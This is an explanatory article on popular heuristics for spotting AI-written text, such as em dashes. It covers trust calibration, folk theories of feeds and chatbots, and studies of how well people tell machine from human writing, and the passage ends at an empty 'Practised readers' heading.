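# Popular beliefs about how machines write, and their effect on trust in AI

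## What does it mean to trust AI in the right measure?

Popular beliefs about how machines write are rules of thumb people use to judge whether a person or an artificial intelligence (AI) program wrote a text. Most concern small features of style, such as long dashes, flawless grammar, a neutral tone or the word "delve". These beliefs became common after chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022. A reader who thinks a machine wrote something may then doubt its contents, the person who signed it, or AI in general, so the beliefs can affect trust whether or not they are accurate.

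A woman opens an email from a colleague about a change of meeting date, sees an em dash (a long dash used like a comma or brackets), and concludes that a chatbot wrote the email. She may be right. More than a billion people use language models every week, and some use them to revise emails, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). But people type em dashes too. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted between 0.33 and 17.12 em dashes per thousand words in eight published essays, with an average of 3.23. Freeburg also had twelve AI models write essays on everyday topics. Two models from Meta used no em dashes, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the highest rate, at 10.62 per thousand words. This is a small study by one independent researcher, and eight essays cannot represent human writing in general. Still, the human and AI ranges in the sample overlap, and the heaviest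 user of em dashes was a person.

It can also be unclear whether a chatbot "wrote" an email, because the colleague may have typed a draft and asked the chatbot to tidy it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that essays edited by models differ greatly from both the writer's draft and the versions people would have produced by editing it themselves. So "machine text" here means text whose wording came from an AI language model, whoever signs it.

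### Why a program has habits of style

Developers train a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the model gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It cannot take back a token once it has added it, as *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) points out in a discussion of models' habit of emphatic self-correction. Because the model chooses every token this way, a word or punctuation mark that training makes slightly more probable will show up again and again. People have habits of style too, but a popular model's habits appear in texts signed by millions of people.

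Part of the cause lies in the training text. Freeburg's explanation for the em dash is that much of this text uses Markdown, a simple notation for formatting web pages that uses rows and strings of hyphens to separate items. In this account, when a user asks the model for plain prose, the headings and bullet points disappear but the em dash remains, because it is the only one of these marks that ordinary prose allows. Freeburg concedes that the idea is hard to test, since it is consistent both with a model that uses many dashes and with one that uses none.

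The other part comes later, when people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones that people prefer. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama model, from before and after this stage, continue the same scientific abstracts. The earlier version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the later one used it 51.4 times. They then asked 400 people to choose between paired abstracts of equal length, one of which had more of the words that the later version favoured. In the 4,039 ratings left after excluding inattentive participants, people chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Juzek and Ward argue that training on many such choices turns this slight preference into a strong habit in the model. That is plausible, but their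 experiment measured only the preference, not whether training amplifies it.

A developer can check its own training records, as OpenAI did in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of its GPT-5.1 model, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The reward signal for that personality had scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The habit, which nobody had intended, then grew at nearly the same rate in answers without the personality. OpenAI has since removed the reward, so the word would have been a good sign of ChatGPT's writing for a few months.

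### Signs, rates and a hundred emails

A sign is a feature of a text that readers take as evidence that a machine, or a person, wrote it, such as the dash in the email. The woman's rule, "a dash means a chatbot", is a heuristic, a quick rule of judgement. The heuristic may rest on a folk theory, an informal account that people use to explain how a technology works and to decide how to act towards it. She might suppose, for example, that chatbots copy the punctuation of old novels.

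The woman wants to know how likely it is that a chatbot wrote this particular email, given the dash. To work that out, she needs three rates. The first two measure how good her heuristic is. The hit rate is the share of machine texts that a reader correctly calls machine-written, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that the reader wrongly calls machine-written. Both depend on the reader as well as on the sign. A practised reader, who has seen a lot of machine text by often using language models for writing, may weigh several signs together and get different rates from a novice. She also needs the base rate, which is the share of all texts in a given setting that are machine-written.

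In this invented example, she receives 100 emails, 20 of them machine-written. A dash appears in 60% of the machine-written emails and 25% of the human ones, and she calls every email with a dash machine-written. The second column below shows what happens if 80 of the 100 emails are machine-written and nothing else changes.

| | 20 of 100 are machine text | 80 of 100 are machine text |
|---|---|---|
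| Machine emails with a dash (hits) | 12 | 48 |
| Human emails with a dash (false alarms) | 20 | 5 |
| Emails she calls machine-written | 32 | 53 |
| Share of those calls that are right | 37.5% | 90.6% |
| Share of all 100 emails she sorts correctly | 72% | 63% |

Her hit rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate 25% in both columns, yet most of her accusations are false in one setting and nearly all are true in the other. The last row shows that she would sort more emails correctly if she ignored dashes. She would get 80 right by calling everything human in the first setting, or everything machine-written in the second.

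In general, with base rate $b$, hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of accusations that are right is

$$\frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

The ratio $h/f$, here 2.4, measures how strongly a dash suggests that a machine wrote the text. Seeing a dash multiplies the odds of machine text by 2.4, which raises them from 1:4 to 2.4:4 in the first setting. If people used dashes as often as chatbots do, the ratio would be 1 and seeing a dash would not change the odds.

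The actual base rate of model-assisted writing varies a good deal. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, put the share of biomedical papers with some help from a language model at 89% at the end of 2025. For astronomy papers in the same year, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates 54%, give or take 8 points. The astronomy figure covers any paper in which a model played some part in the writing. Authors who declare such help mostly name grammar and language editing, so the share of papers that a model wrote outright is presumably much lower. The woman with the email has no such figure for her office.

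A sign can also be informative about a large body of text but nearly useless for judging one item in it. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), a study of press releases from members of the US Congress, found that the share with at least one unspaced em dash rose from about 13% to 24.8%, with the jump coming in 2025 after four stable years. The study missed one of its preset validation criteria, but the pattern is hard to explain without chatbots. Even so, if staff who write unaided still use dashes at the old rate, up to about half of the releases with a dash would have had one anyway. The paper warns against using the dash to judge individual releases.

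When a reader wrongly suspects that AI wrote a text, the harm falls on the writer. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports on writers who say that editors wrongly accused them of using AI because of a detector, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Some writers fear for their reputations and future work. A colleague's hunch leaves less of a record than a detector's score, and the writer may never learn of the suspicion.

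### Calibration

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) consider people well calibrated if, among all the answers to which they assign a given probability, that same proportion turns out to be correct. Of the verdicts about which the woman feels 90% sure, nine in ten should be right. If she feels 90% sure every time she sees a dash, she is badly overconfident in the first column of the table, meaning surer than her record warrants, and almost perfectly calibrated in the second. Because she feels equally sure in both cases, she cannot judge her calibration from that feeling. She would have to find out who really wrote the emails, and people seldom do.

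Trust calibration extends the idea from answers to trust. It means matching trust in a system, a person or a judgement to how reliable it is. The concept is older than chatbots and comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automatic machinery, where the practical problem, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) recounts, was helping operators decide when to rely on their tools. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which later work keeps returning to, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another human being. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from that attitude, though an operator can trust an automatic controller and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

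Lee and See describe calibration with a graph that plots a person's trust against the machine's capability. The two match on the diagonal. The area above it is over-trust, which leads people to misuse the machine. The area below it is what Lee and See called distrust and most later writers call under-trust, which leads people not to use a useful machine. A person can be near the diagonal on average and still misjudge particular tasks. For example, someone who trusts a chatbot moderately with everything may trust it too little to correct the grammar of a letter and too much to supply the quotations. Lee and See would call this low functional specificity, meaning that the person trusts the system as a whole instead of judging each function separately. They also ask for temporal specificity, meaning that trust changes as capability changes, which is hard when the developer replaces a chatbot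 every few months.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes a further condition, that trust counts as calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts a chatbot's arithmetic because it sounds confident may have the right amount of trust, but only by luck, and will also believe its confident mistakes.

Trusting AI in the right measure means trusting a particular system with a particular task as much as its performance on that task warrants, and because of that performance. The right amount of trust can be very high or close to zero.

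### Too much and too little

Lee and See's examples of over-trust come from transport. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. Over-trust in language models is typically less dramatic. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes it as a user passing on a hallucination, a false statement that a model makes in fluent prose, without checking it.

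As an example of under-trust, Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. They also describe an experiment in which people were more confident in their own ability than in an automatic aid that drew on their past behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Under-trust tends to persist because people who do not trust a system do not use it, and so see little of what it can do.

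Information about a system helps only if people can understand it. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that people would either blindly accept or completely reject even a perfectly safe system if nobody understood it. This is one reason to take folk theories seriously, since most chatbot users have no other account of how chatbots work.

### Trust in what?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust generally has three parts: A trusts B to do X. In the email example, A is the woman, B could be herself, her colleague or an AI system, and X is different for each.

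When a reader trusts her own judgment about whether a machine wrote a text, only her record of telling machine text from human text can justify that trust. Some self-trust is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* points out that a person with none would have no chance to learn from mistakes, but also that the best kind is justified.

When she trusts her colleague, she trusts him to mean what the email says, to have checked the new date and perhaps to have given her a minute of his attention. This kind of trust has a moral side that the others lack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Annette Baier held that trust can end in betrayal, while mere reliance can end only in disappointment. A broken alarm clock, for example, doesn't make its owner feel betrayed. Lee and See similarly argue that a machine has no intentions of its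 own and that trust in it isn't mutual, whereas people who trust each other also care how the other sees them. That may be why it can hurt to think that a colleague passed off a chatbot's words as his own, while a chatbot's blunder is only annoying.

People trust an AI system to do a particular job, such as translating a contract or answering a question about tax. How much they should trust it depends on how well it does that job, which has almost nothing to do with its punctuation.

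Judging who wrote a text, judging its sender and deciding how far to trust AI are separate, and a reader can get one wrong without getting the others wrong. Suppose a reader concludes that a chatbot wrote a colleague's email. If he typed every word himself, she is wrong, but she will think less of him only if she also believes that using a chatbot for an email shows a lack of care, and plenty of people don't believe that. If a chatbot did word the email, she can still be wrong to think him careless, since he may have dictated the facts, checked the date twice and used the chatbot because he was writing in his third language. In either case, her trust in AI could be sound. She might be hopeless at guessing who wrote what, yet know that chatbots invent quotations and check every one. Another reader might be excellent at recognising machine text and still believe everything in it.

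Lee and See's review offers some support for this separation. In experiments with simulated industrial plants, operators' trust in an automatic controller was independent of their confidence in themselves, and a fault in one controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked separately. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to take manual control. These experiments tested trust in machines rather than colleagues, so they are suggestive at best. The review also gives a reason to expect that errors will sometimes spread. People often base trust on a person's role or group instead of what that person has done, and Lee and See warn that such trust can collapse when someone assigns the wrong category. "People who let a chatbot write for them" is one such category, and a reader may put a colleague in it because of a single dash.

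## Where do people's ideas about machine writing come from?

The woman who thought her colleague's dash came from a chatbot probably did not invent the rule herself. She may have noticed dashes in ChatGPT's answers, heard about them from a friend, or read about them in a magazine. Researchers began asking where such rules come from before chatbots were common. They studied social media, where people also have to guess how a system works without being able to inspect it.

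### Theories about feeds and playlists

Facebook uses an algorithm, an automatic procedure, to choose which posts each user sees. In 2012 only 38% of people knew this, according to notes in Joho the Blog (2017) on a talk by the computer scientist Karrie Karahalios. To study what people think the algorithm does, Karahalios and others interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative displays of what it had selected (Eslami and colleagues, 2016, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*). They found ten folk theories. One of them, the personal engagement theory, says that the more you like and click on a friend's posts, the more of them you will see. Some participants used an interface with "seams", visible hints about what the algorithm was doing. They formed theories quickly, and participants made plans that depended on their theories.

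In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) looked more closely at where the ideas came from. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at and around a US university about whichever of Facebook, Instagram or Twitter each posted to most. Each participant arranged cards with factors they had mentioned themselves to show how the platform chose posts. The interviewers then gave them more cards, with factors from earlier research, and watched whether the arrangement changed.

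89% of participants drew on their own experience of the platform. One had noticed a button for hiding a type of content and concluded that content type must affect the ranking. Half the participants combined such observations with news articles or what friends told them. One woman suspected from her own feed that likes and comments mattered, and became sure when her boyfriend told her the same thing, which he had read in a stranger's post on Reddit.

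DeVito and colleagues classed 17 of the 28 theories as malleable, because the people who held them admitted to guessing or readily rearranged the cards. Another eight were rigid. The people who held these spoke confidently, sometimes claimed expertise, and ignored the new cards or put them at the bottom. They had also tended to rely on their own observations, with little input from anyone else. Eight people are weak evidence, but the firmest beliefs may be the ones that others have had the least chance to correct.

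*Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify*, by Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues, draws on interviews with 30 users in Costa Rica, four focus groups with 22 users, and drawings people made of how the recommendations worked. Two theories stood out. In one, Spotify is a kind of social being that watches its users and recommends songs based on what it learns. In the other, it is a machine that gives good recommendations to people who train it properly. The second theory gives listeners a practical reason to be careful about what they play.

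Ytre-Arne and Moe (2020), in *Folk theories of algorithms*, sorted the open-ended answers from a representative 2019 survey of Norwegians into five theories, in which algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. These theories are closer to complaints and compliments than to explanations. The answers can show how people feel about algorithms, but not whether anyone acted differently as a result.

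### Were the theories right?

For the most part, nobody knows whether these beliefs are correct, because all four studies recorded them without testing them against the real system. DeVito and colleagues' interviewers told participants that there were no wrong answers, and when someone asked whether a theory was correct, the interviewers said they did not know. The researchers could not check the theories because the companies keep the details of their ranking secret.

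*What's the Folk Theory?* (French and Hancock, 2017) collected metaphors for Facebook's and Twitter's feeds from 3,375 people, then used two further samples of about 1,500 each to group the metaphors into underlying theories. These larger samples give a better idea of which beliefs go together, but not of which are true. Quartz's news report on the Facebook study, *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"*, remarks that folk theories often diverge from the truth. That is fair as a general comment, but it is not based on a measurement of the study's ten theories, and the same report notes that Facebook would not tell anyone precisely how its feed worked.

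The companies sometimes publish part of the answer. Tas and Wang (2015), in *A Better Understanding of “Hide”*, wrote on Facebook's site that liking, commenting on and sharing posts were among the main factors in what appeared at the top of the feed, and that hiding a post was usually a strong sign that the person did not want it. So the personal engagement theory was at least roughly right, as were the boyfriend and the stranger on Reddit. This is thin evidence about how accurate such theories are, because it checks one theory against one paragraph from the company.

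People's ideas about a system may also change it. Bucher (2016), who studied tweets and interviewed 25 Facebook users, argues that people's ideas about Facebook's algorithm help shape it. This can happen if the algorithm ranks posts by clicks and people choose what to click based on how they think it works.

A theory can be useful without being right. One of DeVito and colleagues' participants, a student from India, wanted friends at home to see photographs of life in America, but the posts got little attention. While searching Instagram for a football tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, started using them, and reported more attention from those friends. DeVito and colleagues call such a theory "good enough", whether or not it is technically correct. The student believed that hashtags were the main factor in who saw a post, but the extra attention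 does not establish that, because it would have come even if hashtags were a minor factor among twenty.

The student could at least see whether the photographs got more attention, whereas a person who guesses who wrote an email seldom finds out.

### Theories about chatbots

In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults and found that 86% correctly said chatbots write and answer questions with text. But 42% had never used one, so their ideas about how chatbots write must have come from somewhere other than experience.

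In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups to find out how ordinary users explain chatbots to themselves. Like the social media users, these people drew conclusions from what the system did when they used it. They also interpreted technical terms such as "machine learning" and compared chatbots to familiar objects. Their theories then shaped how they used the chatbot. Focus groups help researchers learn how people reason, but they are a poor way to find out how many people hold a belief or how often it is right.

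Comparing beliefs with the real system is easier here because the basic design of language models is public. Lin (2026) does this for six popular beliefs in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. In Lin's view, each belief starts from something true but wrongly treats it as a full explanation. In the table, "weights" are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

| Belief | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
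|---|---|---|
| A language model is just autocomplete, or a "stochastic parrot" | Developers first train it to predict the next token | Later training and added tools change what the finished product can do |
| Its output is the average of the internet | Training captures which continuations are likely | Bland output mostly reflects settings and later training, which developers can change |
| It only copies its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
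| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed while people use it | The product may store chats or profiles separately and feed them back in |
| Its manners are a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Training for good behaviour changes the same weights that hold its knowledge |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill does not prove feelings, and the lack of a body does not disprove skill |

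Lin's paper contains no data and doesn't measure how many people hold each belief, though it cites a user study in which people confused generating text with searching for it. The verdicts are one psychologist's judgments, and philosophers would disagree about the last row.

Several of these beliefs imply something about style. If a chatbot's output is the average of the internet, machine text should be bland and neutral. If a chatbot understands nothing, a moving or funny paragraph should be human. Lin rejects the first inference, attributing the familiar "assistant voice" to cautious standing instructions and a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model stick to its most likely words. Readers who expect every chatbot to sound like that are generalizing from the default settings of a few products.

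Lin also points out that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the education of the person giving it, so researchers and policymakers have folk theories too. Several of these theories began as careful arguments by experts. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of very large models, covering where their data came from and what harm their text might do. People then repeated the phrase without the critique, and it became a general claim about what a language model is. A remark about punctuation lost its context in the same way, but much faster.

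### The dash becomes a rule

The earliest complaints about ChatGPT's em dashes came from its users. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT Em Dash*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes and fads, traces the idea that the mark reveals machine writing to a post of 2 October 2024 in a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. The writer asked whether others had noticed how often ChatGPT used em dashes, and said they were a giveaway because "they're not on a keyboard". In November another user complained that ChatGPT kept using the mark even when told not to. Slate's *ChatGPT Has Ruined the Em Dash* (2025), the notes to a podcast episode, also traces the dispute to a question a developer asked in 2024.

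The users had noticed a real pattern. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later said in an interview quoted in 99% Invisible's radio documentary *The Em Dash* that OpenAI had added more em dashes because users liked them, and that there were now probably too many. This differs from Freeburg's explanation, which is based on the formatting of the training text, though both could be partly true.

The Reddit writer's reason was much weaker than the observation. Ordinary keyboards have no em dash key, but Crick (2026), in *Who will speak for the em dash?*, points out that Mac users can type one by holding three keys together, and that Microsoft Word has been turning typed hyphens into longer dashes for nearly thirty years. Many people have therefore produced em dashes without knowing it. Even so, a Reddit user later relied on the keyboard theory to accuse Bryan Vance, a journalist in Portland, Oregon,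 of having ChatGPT write a newsletter about grocery prices. 99% Invisible reports that Vance wrote it himself and likes the dash.

Many human writers have used dashes heavily, as some AI models do. Keith Houston, who wrote a history of punctuation marks, tells 99% Invisible that a medieval Italian scholar, Boncompagno da Signa, used a flat dash to end sentences, though the practice did not catch on. Shakespeare's First Folio has dashes where characters break off or lose their thread, and Laurence Sterne filled *Tristram Shandy* with them in 1759 to make the narrator seem to be thinking aloud. By the documentary's count, *Jane Eyre* has one dash every ninety words, or about 11 per thousand, slightly more than the heaviest user among the AI models in Freeburg's sample. People have also objected to dashes for centuries. Jonathan Swift mocked them in verse, but he was complaining about bad taste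 and had no reason to doubt that a person had written them.

In the first months of 2025, the idea that long dashes are a sign of AI writing spread beyond the forums. In January, a LinkedIn user posted about the "weird" long dashes and blamed ChatGPT. On 11 February, a writer named Paul Skallas told followers on X that the dash was a quick way to detect AI, since people used it perhaps once or twice in a text while chatbots used it often. The post got over 11,000 likes in two months, according to Know Your Meme. Crick adds that recruiters were already sharing the idea on LinkedIn in late 2024, when they presumably had many applications to judge.

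The name "the ChatGPT hyphen" came from a comment on a post by PrettyLittleThing, a fast-fashion brand, which had announced a new look using several em dashes. Daisy Reed and Sapna Rao discussed the comment on their podcast, LuxeGen, and the clip appeared on Instagram on 22 March 2025. Accounts of the comment differ. In the news article *Gen Z Has Figured Out A Dead Giveaway That You're Using ChatGPT*, Steber quotes it as being about the hyphen, but in the clip as 99% Invisible plays it, the comment is about the brand letting ChatGPT write the post. The podcasters ended with a joking public service announcement to take the hyphens out. Rao gave students the same advice about essays, adding that she can "always tell".

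The podcasters had a more careful rule than the one that spread. Reed had noticed that ChatGPT put no spaces around its dashes, and thought the missing spaces were the suspicious part. Even that rule would wrongly flag some human writers, since, as Crick explains, American house style puts no spaces around the dash, while British writers usually leave them. Skallas's version depended on how often the dash appeared. The version that Crick says everyone has now met is easier to repeat because it drops both conditions, but those conditions were what made the earlier rules worth considering. It holds that any piece of writing containing an em dash was written by a machine.

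Steber tested the rule by asking ChatGPT to announce an invented business rebrand. The announcement had no em dashes. They appeared only when she asked for some, and then without spaces. One prompt proves little either way, but the article kept its headline about a dead giveaway, so a reader who saw only the headline would have learned the rule without the exception.

After that, newspapers, magazines and broadcasters did much to spread the idea. A November report on the public radio station KZYX (2025) credits LuxeGen with taking the term into the mainstream and describes the months of think pieces, newsletters and LinkedIn posts that followed. The dash also appeared in lists of signs of machine writing, such as one in the magazine *Prospect* that included "delve", "tapestry" and an eager tone. A list like this makes each item look better supported than it is, because a reader who has seen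 "delve" in a chatbot's answer may accept the rest.

The dash's defenders also helped spread the idea that it is a sign of machine writing, because each defence has to begin by explaining the accusation. When Crick set out to write in its favour in 2026, a search showed that such defences had become a genre, with a campaign site, a petition to Harvard from one of its undergraduates, an arcade game, and celebrity testimony. Schellewald (2022), in *Theorizing stories about algorithms as a mechanism*, draws on research on TikTok to argue that the stories people tell each other about an algorithm bring them back to making sense of it, and so sustain shared ideas about it. The keyboard theory and the tale of the PrettyLittleThing comment are stories of this kind, and people can tell them without having used a chatbot.

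The rule that em dashes are a sign of AI writing has also changed how people write, much as theories about feeds changed how people posted. Reddit users have asked whether they should stop using em dashes so that nobody thinks they used AI, and KZYX reports that some people have decided they should. A writer who deletes a dash to avoid sounding like a chatbot is trying to control how others see them, as DeVito and colleagues' participants were. As the habit spreads, it will also change how much readers can infer from a dash.

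## How well can people tell machine text from human text?

Researchers who test readers know who wrote each text because they choose the texts themselves. In a typical experiment, they gather passages by people, have a language model write others on the same subjects, and ask readers to label each passage "human" or "AI". If half the passages are machine text, a reader who guesses at random will be right about 50% of the time, which researchers call chance.

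### Ordinary readers

Most readers do little better than chance at telling machine text from human text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 that tested whether people could recognise AI-made text, images or voices. In 17 of the studies, the researchers doubted that people could beat chance, and in six they concluded that people could. Scores for text ranged from 28%, for 20 university instructors trying to identify machine translations into Arabic, to 100%, for two expert poets who both recognised an AI poem.

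The studies differed too much for Ramos to pool them all, but the review gives an average accuracy of 58% for text. That average covers seven studies of application statements or academic writing, weighted by number of readers. The seven studies had only 178 readers in total, and 123 of them took part in just two. In one, 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German theses and recognised 57% of the machine texts and 64% of the human ones. In the other, 60 trainee teachers read school essays and were right 49.9% of the time. The 58% therefore describes how well people in universities and hospitals judge polished, formal prose, and is a poor guide to emails or social media posts.

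Ramos also counted how many results were clearly above 50%, and found only two among the 24 for text. That count is stricter than it looks, because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of readers and not from the number of texts they judged. With two readers, even a perfect score leaves a range of roughly 34% to 100%. This method therefore does not count the result of two people who assessed applications to a physiotherapy programme as better than guessing, although they recognised AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Ramos also screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 results from one database, Scopus, which can miss work that computer scientists publish as preprints.

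Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that people could not tell machine-written news from human-written news. They collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, mostly university-educated Europeans. Each person read short news texts and moved a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", with a separate slider for whether the news seemed legitimate or fake. The machine texts came from six models, including GPT-4o. The average rating for every model was close to the middle of the scale, and the human texts scored almost the same.

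Despite the number of judgements, this isn't strong evidence, because about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgements followed that proportion, only about 46 were of human writing, and a comparison with so few could easily miss a modest difference. The paper's figures also conflict. It reports that everyone judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, more than twice the total it gives.

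People who said they knew a lot about fake news judged the source of texts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. This may reflect real skill, or it may result from the skew, since anyone inclined to suspect machines will look accurate when nearly every text comes from one. Accuracy also rose over a person's first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when people increasingly called everything fake, though few participants probably read that many.

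A single accuracy figure can also hide how readers make their judgements. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that people recognised 67.3% of the posts a person had written and 43.0% of those a model had altered. The counts in the paper imply that readers could partly tell the two apart, since they called 43% of the altered posts AI but only about 22% of the human posts. Overall accuracy was still only about 49%, close to chance, because about three quarters of the judgements concerned altered posts. In the terms of the email example, the readers' hit rate was nearly twice their false-alarm rate, a lower ratio than for the dash in that invented case. Readers mostly assumed that a person had written the post, which spares most human writers from false suspicion but lets most machine text go undetected.

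### Worse than a coin

In an earlier experiment, people did slightly worse than chance at telling ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, gave 1,634 people ten poems each. Five were by one famous poet, such as Chaucer, Emily Dickinson or Sylvia Plath, and five were ChatGPT-3.5's imitations of that poet. Readers were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgements, and with that many judgements the result is very unlikely to be bad luck. They were more likely to call a ChatGPT poem human than a real poet's poem, which suggests that they shared some mistaken ideas about how to tell the two apart.

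In a second experiment, another 696 people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities. They rated the machine poems higher on 13, including rhythm and beauty, and about equal on originality. Yet people who were told that a poem came from AI rated it lower, whoever had written it. Porter and Machery suggest that readers who rarely read poetry preferred the machine poems because they were easier to understand. The researchers think these readers expected AI to write badly, so they took their enjoyment of a poem as evidence of a human poet and mistook a difficult line by T. S. Eliot for nonsense from a program.

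The computer scientist Ernest Davis found that the ChatGPT poems in Porter and Machery's collection used very few poetic forms. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) proposes calling a poem machine-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme in one of two common patterns. This rule sorts about 88% of the poems correctly. Davis devised it after seeing the poems, which gives it an advantage, but it also correctly classified as human-written 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of English verse. Porter and Machery's readers may have treated rhyme as a human skill, although 89% of the ChatGPT poems rhymed throughout and only 40% of the human ones did.

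Japanese texts show the same gap between measurable differences and what readers notice. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 public comments written by people with 350 texts from seven AI systems. Simple statistics, such as how often each text used particular function words (small grammatical words like "of" and "but"), generally separated the two groups. Human readers struggled to tell them apart because they did not know which features to check.

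### What changes the score

Readers can tell machine text from human text well in some genres and badly in others. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers correctly identified 154 of 160 answers by human specialists and 112 of 160 by chatbots, an overall accuracy of 83.1%. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, people recognised therapists' replies to patients 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2%. Both tests compared health professionals with chatbots, so the subject alone cannot explain the gap. Perhaps busy eye doctors write clipped answers, which chatbots seldom do, while therapists choose their words carefully and so sound more like chatbots.

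Accuracy also varies between individual texts. In the therapy study, readers recognised the therapists' reply to one case 77.8% of the time and their reply to another 39.4% of the time. Personal profiles seem to be among the harder genres. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of book reviews, cites an accuracy of 50 to 52% across six experiments by Jakesch and colleagues.

People can be much better at detecting AI when they expect it. In one study in Ramos's review, 21 women chatted with a partner who might be a person or a program. Those who knew beforehand that the partner might be AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. The study is tiny, but it affects how to interpret nearly all the others, because participants in most experiments are told that some of the texts are machine-written. Those experiments measure how well people detect AI when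 they are looking for it, and people usually aren't looking for it when they read their email.

Longer text can be harder to identify, even though it contains more evidence. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, people who judged answers to open survey questions were right 76% of the time, but the odds of a correct call fell by 6.1% with each additional word. At that rate, a reader who is right 76% of the time at one length would be right about 63% of the time when the answers are ten words longer. This may be peculiar to surveys, where many people write a few untidy words that are easy to recognize as human, while a long, tidy answer could come from a person or a chatbot.

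According to *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, people in early studies could detect the output of weaker models, but with newer models they often do no better than chance. A stronger model is not always harder to recognise, though. Readers of the LinkedIn posts spotted 48.9% of those altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 37.2% of those altered by Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model from Google. Loth and colleagues found no significant difference among the six models they tested. A powerful model with a distinctive style may be easier to recognise than a weak one that changes little.

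Readers also do better when they can compare. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, experts in medicine and the humanities saw a human's text and ChatGPT's together, and could effectively pick out ChatGPT's. Part of this advantage is mathematical. Suppose each text gives a reader an impression of "machine-ness", which varies from text to text but is higher on average for machine text. A reader with a single text has to decide how strong an impression is strong enough to call it machine-written, while a reader with a pair only has to pick the text that gives the stronger impression. In the standard model of such judgements, a reader who would be right 69% of the time with single texts will be right 76% of the time with pairs, despite being no more perceptive. The woman who suspected her colleague had only one email to judge. Opening a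 few that he sent before 2022 would have given her something closer to a pair.

Most of these tests allow only two answers, human or machine, and many real texts fit neither. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* used five kinds of text, from purely human through light and heavy AI editing to purely AI. The raters were right 19% of the time. Of 30 texts that people had written without help, they called 12 a mixture and 13 AI, and recognised 5. They did no better with the 30 purely AI texts, calling 17 a mixture and 10 human. Ordinary readers who struggle with two categories are unlikely to be able to tell whether a colleague used a chatbot to fix the commas in a message or to write all of it.

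### Practised readers

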